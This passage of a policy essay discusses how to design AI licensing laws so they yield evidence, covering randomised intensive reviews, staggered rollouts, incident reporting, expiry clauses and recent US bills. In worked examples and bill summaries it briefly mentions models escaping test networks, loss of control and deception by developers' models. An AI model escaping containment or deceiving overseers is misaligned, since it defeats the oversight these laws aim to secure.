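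Early data also lose much of their value if definitions change. The US Census Bureau rewrote its annual health insurance survey just as the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, was taking effect, so researchers had trouble separating the effect of the law from that of the new questions. Kay and Migueis recommend *dual reporting*, in which firms report under both the old and the new definitions for a limited time. If officials raised the threshold for an AI licence from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, developers of models between the two could keep reporting incidents for two years, which would show whether anything got worse when they no longer needed a licence. The extra cost is low if companies can keep using their existing systems.

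Officials can also write down what outcome they expect from the law, when it should start and how large the effect should be, before anyone knows which choices would make the law look successful. Past forecasts suggest that they need this discipline. *Environmental Regulation Going Retro*, by Wiener and Ribeiro, describes studies in which fewer than half of the official forecasts came within 25 per cent of the actual result. The errors went in both directions, partly because companies overstated their costs and analysts assumed that technology would not improve.

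The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a system of this kind for jobs, proposed in the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026. The Labor Department would forecast employment in at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead, and keep a public archive of the forecasts and their scores. Each forecast would be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so about 60 per cent of outcomes should fall inside. If the outcomes for 15 occupations all fell inside, the ranges were probably too wide. With well-judged ranges and independent occupations, that would happen only about once in 2,000 times. A licensing authority could similarly forecast its refusals, its delays and the share of test networks still connected after a year.

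The archive would cost little. But an accurate forecast shows only that officials understood what would happen with the law. They could correctly predict that connected networks would fall from 30 to 5 per cent when the companies might have disconnected them without the law. Officials should therefore also forecast what would happen without it, although nobody can score that forecast directly.

### Starting companies at different times

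A law can apply to some companies a year before others, which gives researchers a comparison group for that year. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission moved American share prices from fractions to decimals in stages, partly to study the effects. From 2002, dealers had to report their trades in large, highly rated corporate bonds, and the rule later applied to smaller and riskier bonds too. Researchers compared bonds the rule already covered with bonds it did not yet cover.

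If a licensing law covered ten AI developers, officials could pick five at random to be licensed first. There are 252 ways to choose five companies from ten, so if licensing had no effect, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five companies licensed early improved more than all of the other five. With one licensed company and five unlicensed ones, the chance that the licensed company improved most would be 1 in 6, so that result would be much weaker evidence.

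The comparison ends when the second group joins, so it suits effects that appear quickly, such as delays or changes to test networks. Developers in the second group would probably start preparing during the first year, which would hide part of the effect. Five developers of powerful models would also be working without a licence for that year. This is easiest to accept if the government has too few trained inspectors to start with all ten.

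A *pilot* is a smaller version of the same idea. The commission once raised the minimum price step for some shares from one cent to five and kept it at one cent for others. Pilots are less informative when firms volunteer for them, as they do for the current American scheme for frontier models, because the volunteers may already be the more careful companies.

### Companies just above and below a threshold

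Many rules apply only to firms above a certain size. Firms just above the threshold are usually much like firms just below it, so a sudden difference in outcomes between the two groups probably comes from the rule. Statisticians call this comparison a *regression discontinuity* design. It needs no lottery and adds little cost if the rule would have had a threshold anyway.

Exempting some firms can also reveal a law's side effects. Congress limited the fees that large American banks charge shops for debit card payments, but exempted smaller banks. According to a study that Kay and Migueis cite, the large banks lost a lot of fee income compared with the exempt ones, then recovered more than 90 per cent of it by charging their depositors more. A regulator who looked only at card fees would have thought the banks had borne the cost.

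Comparing firms just below and just above a legal threshold fails if firms stay small to avoid the law, or if several rules start at the same threshold. It also measures the law's effect only on firms near the threshold, and in AI there may be almost none. Under the FRONTIER Act, the strictest duties apply to a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An evaluator would want several companies that spent $9 billion and several that spent $11 billion, but there might be only one of each.

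### Random extra inspections

Kay and Migueis suggest that bank regulators could learn more by choosing at random which banks get extra supervision, as long as every bank gets an adequate minimum. For example, regulators could vary how often examiners visit or how many go.

Suppose 40 developers apply for a licence to train an AI model. All must pass a standard review, and officials choose 20 at random to also undergo an intensive review, in which inspectors spend weeks with the company's staff and systems. A year later, a separate team gives all 40 models the same test without knowing which reviews each had. The team finds serious faults in 10 of the 20 models that had only the standard review and in 4 of the 20 that also had the intensive one.

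If those percentages are the true risks, chance will still move the measured difference around. Its standard error is

*√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.143*

The difference must be at least 1.96 × 0.143, or 28 percentage points, to be statistically significant. The true difference is 30 points, only just above that, so the study has about a 55 per cent chance of detecting it. Fisher's exact test, a stricter method for small groups, would detect it only 41 per cent of the time. More applicants help, but a smaller effect is much harder to find:

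| Applicants | Power if faults fall from 50% to 20% | Power if faults fall from 50% to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 16% |
| 80 | 84% | 28% |
| 120 | 95% | 39% |

Even so, officials would have some answer in a year or so, whereas the earlier calculation for severe incidents needed 60 years before the law and 60 after. The random draw also removes most of the arguments over comparison groups that are common in research on gun laws.

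Even with more applicants, the experiment would measure only the effect of intensive review compared with standard review, not the effect of requiring a licence at all. It would also count faults rather than disasters. If intensive review catches common faults but misses the rare one that leads to a catastrophe, the results will look excellent even though the danger is unchanged.

Real applications would also be less independent than these. There are only about ten leading developers, so 40 applications would average about four each. A company that learned something from an intensive review of one model would probably use it on its other three, which would make the two groups look more alike. Officials could assign whole companies to one group or the other instead, but each group would then have only about five companies.

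Withdrawals can mislead in the other direction. Suppose 10 of 20 applicants have faulty models, and intensive review improves none of them, but 6 of the 10 drop out when they hear that inspectors are coming. Only 4 of the remaining 14 models have faults, so the fault rate falls from 50 to 29 per cent and the review seems to have worked. The authority needs to follow the six as well, because they may have given up or may have trained the same models in another country.

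### Whether a lottery for safety checks is fair

A company that draws the intensive review may fall months behind a rival that doesn't. Kay and Migueis reply that people already accept lotteries for juries, military drafts and medical trials, because everyone faces the same odds beforehand. They think randomising is easier to justify when nobody knows whether a policy works and when unequal treatment does little harm. A three-month delay could be very expensive for an AI company, so officials might have to exempt a company from the next draw after an intensive review.

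The more serious complaint is that 20 models get less scrutiny than they could have had. If each has a 2 per cent risk of causing a severe incident and intensive review would halve it, leaving 20 out adds 0.2 expected incidents. That is far too much added risk to accept for a faster answer if the authority could have reviewed all 40 intensively. But if it has inspectors for only 20, 20 models would miss out anyway, and the lottery loses only the benefit of having officials pick the most dangerous 20.

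Supporters can answer that all 40 applicants still meet the minimum. That is a good answer if the minimum would be acceptable as the rule for everyone, but not if officials lowered it to make room for the experiment. Officials can reduce the danger further by sending the most worrying applications straight to intensive review and assigning the rest by lot, though this shrinks the study. Running the common test before release would also give developers a chance to fix any problems found.

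### Reports and records

Companies report more near misses when they won't be punished for reporting them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 proposal by ARI, an American advocacy group, would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, but would penalise false statements. Authorities would give up some easy punishments. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, or companies could escape punishment for anything by disclosing it.

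More reports can mean more honesty or more accidents, as happened with French reactors, but regulators can use random inspections to tell the two apart. Suppose developers report 90 escapes from test networks in a year. Inspectors read a random sample of test logs and find 20 escapes, 12 of which the developers had already reported. That suggests that developers report 60 per cent of escapes, so the real total is about 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150. The next year, developers report 108 escapes, and inspectors find 20 in their sample, 18 of which the developers had already reported. The estimated total is now 108 ÷ 0.9 = 120, a fifth lower than the year before, even though reports rose by a fifth.

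A sample of 20 is too small to rely on, since a true share of 40 or 80 per cent could easily produce 12 out of 20. The method also overestimates honesty if inspectors tend to miss the same escapes that developers hide.

An authority should also keep every refused, withdrawn and altered application. Researchers could later use these files to find out whether refused applicants gave up, moved abroad or came back with a safer plan. If a developer changed its plan after officials asked questions, the two versions would show what the review had altered. Storage is cheap, but the files would contain trade secrets and be valuable to spies. They would also miss companies that never applied, and difficult points that some developers would settle in informal calls before filing. The authority could ask its staff to log those calls.

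Someone other than the licensing authority should be able to analyse the data. Wiener and Ribeiro note that agencies may hesitate to do reviews that could cast doubt on their earlier work. The Securities and Exchange Commission has some analysts help draft a rule and others evaluate it, which takes more staff. Outside researchers would be even more independent, but they would need access to the data.

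Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose ways to give outsiders deep access without leaking secrets, such as letting a few members of an audit team read sensitive files on the company's premises. They define four levels of assurance but consider the two highest not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. Evaluators should therefore record the date and exact model version with every finding. Otherwise, they may unknowingly compare different products when they compare audits from before and after a law.

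### Expiry dates

A law that expires unless the legislature renews it forces somebody to ask whether it worked. But the deadline doesn't produce evidence by itself, and the law can lapse for reasons unrelated to whether it worked, as the American chemical security programme did when one senator blocked its renewal. Companies may also put off expensive changes if they expect the law to expire.

The period has to be long enough for reviewers to learn something. Two years of full operation might be enough to measure delays and changes to test networks, but it is far too short to measure an effect on severe incidents. At the invented rate of 0.6 incidents a year used earlier, the chance of seeing none in two years is 30 per cent if the law does nothing and 55 per cent if it halves the risk.

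A sensible law would specify the questions for the review, the data it will use, the body that will carry it out, and a deadline well before the law expires. It should also specify what happens to the records if the law lapses.

### What the American bills would leave behind

The June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have its transparency and auditing rules expire after three years. Large developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, so there might be only two years of full operation to study. The two sections that expire don't call for any evaluation of whether they reduced harm. The official in charge would report to Congress every year on recent developments and on gaps in the office's powers, which is useful but wouldn't show whether the rules worked.

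The expiry date seems to have more to do with politics than evaluation. For the same three years, the draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) presents the short period as a way to make that trade acceptable after an attempt at a ten-year freeze failed.

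Some of the data would be hard for an evaluator to use. Congress would receive anonymous, combined figures on safety incidents. Each incident report would have to give the date, the reason the incident was serious and whether it involved a model in internal use, but not the number of training runs or tests in which it could have happened. The commerce secretary could require that number by regulation, and should, because an evaluator can't calculate an incident rate without it. Audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Developers would have to keep them for five years, but the section that requires this expires after three, so the duty might lapse early.

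The draft's safety rules became part of the FRONTIER Act in July, and the Act's official summary lists no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes several improvements for an evaluator. Large developers would publish their yearly compliance audits, with sensitive parts removed. Whenever the commerce secretary suspended work on a model, the order would have to state the reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. Those orders would be a good source of case studies. GAO would report every year on whether the auditors are independent, but not on whether the law makes AI safer.

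The June draft counted any failure of a model's safeguards as a critical safety incident. The sponsors dropped this from the July version, which they introduced in the US House of Representatives. Its definition covers stolen models, loss of control, harm from a catastrophe and some kinds of deception. This change would lose valuable data, because a developer might not have to report a safeguard that failed without causing harm, and evaluators need to know about such precursors.

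Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It would require incident reports within 15 days, but only for incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began inside such a test. The reporting requirement might therefore not cover the most informative near misses of 2026.

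Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal that comes closer to building evaluation into the law. The Energy Department would test advanced models and, within 360 days, use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Testing first is sensible, but a year is very little time to build a testing programme and learn from it.

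ARI has the best review clause of the group. Its proposed regime would expire after nine years. Its parts would be reviewed separately during the later years, and GAO would review each part before the end. In one phase, a government team and a private auditor would examine the same developer for the same risks, so researchers could compare their lists of faults and estimate how many both had missed. The proposal has no comparison group and doesn't define success. It also forbids officials to lower the level of safety once they have set it, so they could do little if a review found a standard too strict.

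Comparing states doesn't isolate a state law's effect well, because the same few developers sell in every state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which no state had done before. An audit for Illinois would change the models that people use in Ohio too.

### How to decide while proof is missing

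Even a well-designed law will leave legislators without proof about disasters for many years. They disagree about what to do in the meantime.

One view is that a costly rule should show benefits or lapse. Kay and Migueis list reasons to suspect that officials overestimate the benefits of their own rules, including optimism, ideology and pressure from special interests. Rules also tend to survive because the people they harm often don't know it. Current American policy leans toward this view. A 2025 executive order requires the combined cost of the year's new and repealed rules to be "significantly less than zero", so an expensive new licensing rule would have to come with larger savings elsewhere.

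The opposite view is that irreversible harm justifies acting first. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary licensing requirement later, but nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that a particular AI risk is real. Licensing can also do irreversible harm if it delays a model that would have helped to find a cure for a disease.

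Many researchers want early rules to be chosen partly for the evidence they will produce. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), argue that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They favour testing before release, more openness from companies and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues similarly want the first goal of regulation to be finding and studying the risks, and their list of 15 measures includes registering models and reporting incidents. Bommasani and Casper are also among the many co-authors of the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, though co-authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

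Their remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policy that follows hype, while Casper and colleagues worry more about demands for proof that nobody can meet. Neither position settles whether a government should be able to refuse permission for a training run before the evidence is available.

### Ten years without a disaster

Suppose a licensing regime has run for ten years and there has been no severe incident. There were 30 training runs a year, as in the earlier example. At the start, a legislator gave even odds to two possible risks without a licence, 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent a run, and separately gave even odds to the licence halving the risk or doing nothing. Each of the four combinations began with a probability of 25 per cent:

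| Risk per run without a licence | Effect of the licence | Chance of ten clean years | Probability after ten clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2% | Halves it | 5% | 4% |
| 0.2% | None | 55% | 41% |
| 0.2% | Halves it | 74% | 55% |

The probability that the licence works has risen only from 50 to 59 per cent, while the probability that the risk was low all along has risen from 50 to 96 per cent. So the clean record is mainly evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared, and only weak evidence that the licence works.

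Someone who wants proof that a costly rule works before keeping it would let this one lapse, since 59 per cent is far from proof. Whether that is wise depends on how bad an incident could be. On these probabilities, the licence prevents about 0.028 severe incidents a year, or one every 36 years. If each would cause $1 billion in damage, the benefit is about $28 million a year, and a licence that cost $500 million a year should go. If each would cause $1 trillion in damage, the benefit is about $28 billion a year, and the same licence is well worth keeping. The main weakness of requiring proof is that it would end the licence in both cases.

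Those who would act first would keep the licence, but they need to explain what record would change their minds. If they would discount ten clean years and take a disaster to show only that the rules were too weak, then no result could lead to repeal. They have a strong reply, which is that the table treats the risk as constant for ten years, while the models of the eleventh year may be far more dangerous than those of the first. But that is a prediction about particular abilities, so they could write it down in advance and check it when the new models arrive.

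A licensing regime designed to produce evidence would give legislators more than a clean record to judge it by. With 40 applications a year, it would have results from 400 after ten years, enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in the rate of serious faults between intensive and standard review. Legislators would also know how long the delays were and how often officials had misjudged a model they approved, and they could keep only the checks that had found problems. They still wouldn't know how often a serious fault leads to a disaster, but by then they could no longer justify an expensive rule by the evidence it might produce.

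For the first few years, choosing rules for the evidence they will produce seems the best of the three approaches, especially for cheap duties such as registering runs, reporting near misses and keeping records. It is less useful for the power to refuse a training run, because a refusal could cost far more and leaves no finished model to test. A legislature that creates that power early relies mostly on a judgement of how bad the worst incident could be, and it should publish that judgement with the law so that later reviewers can challenge it.
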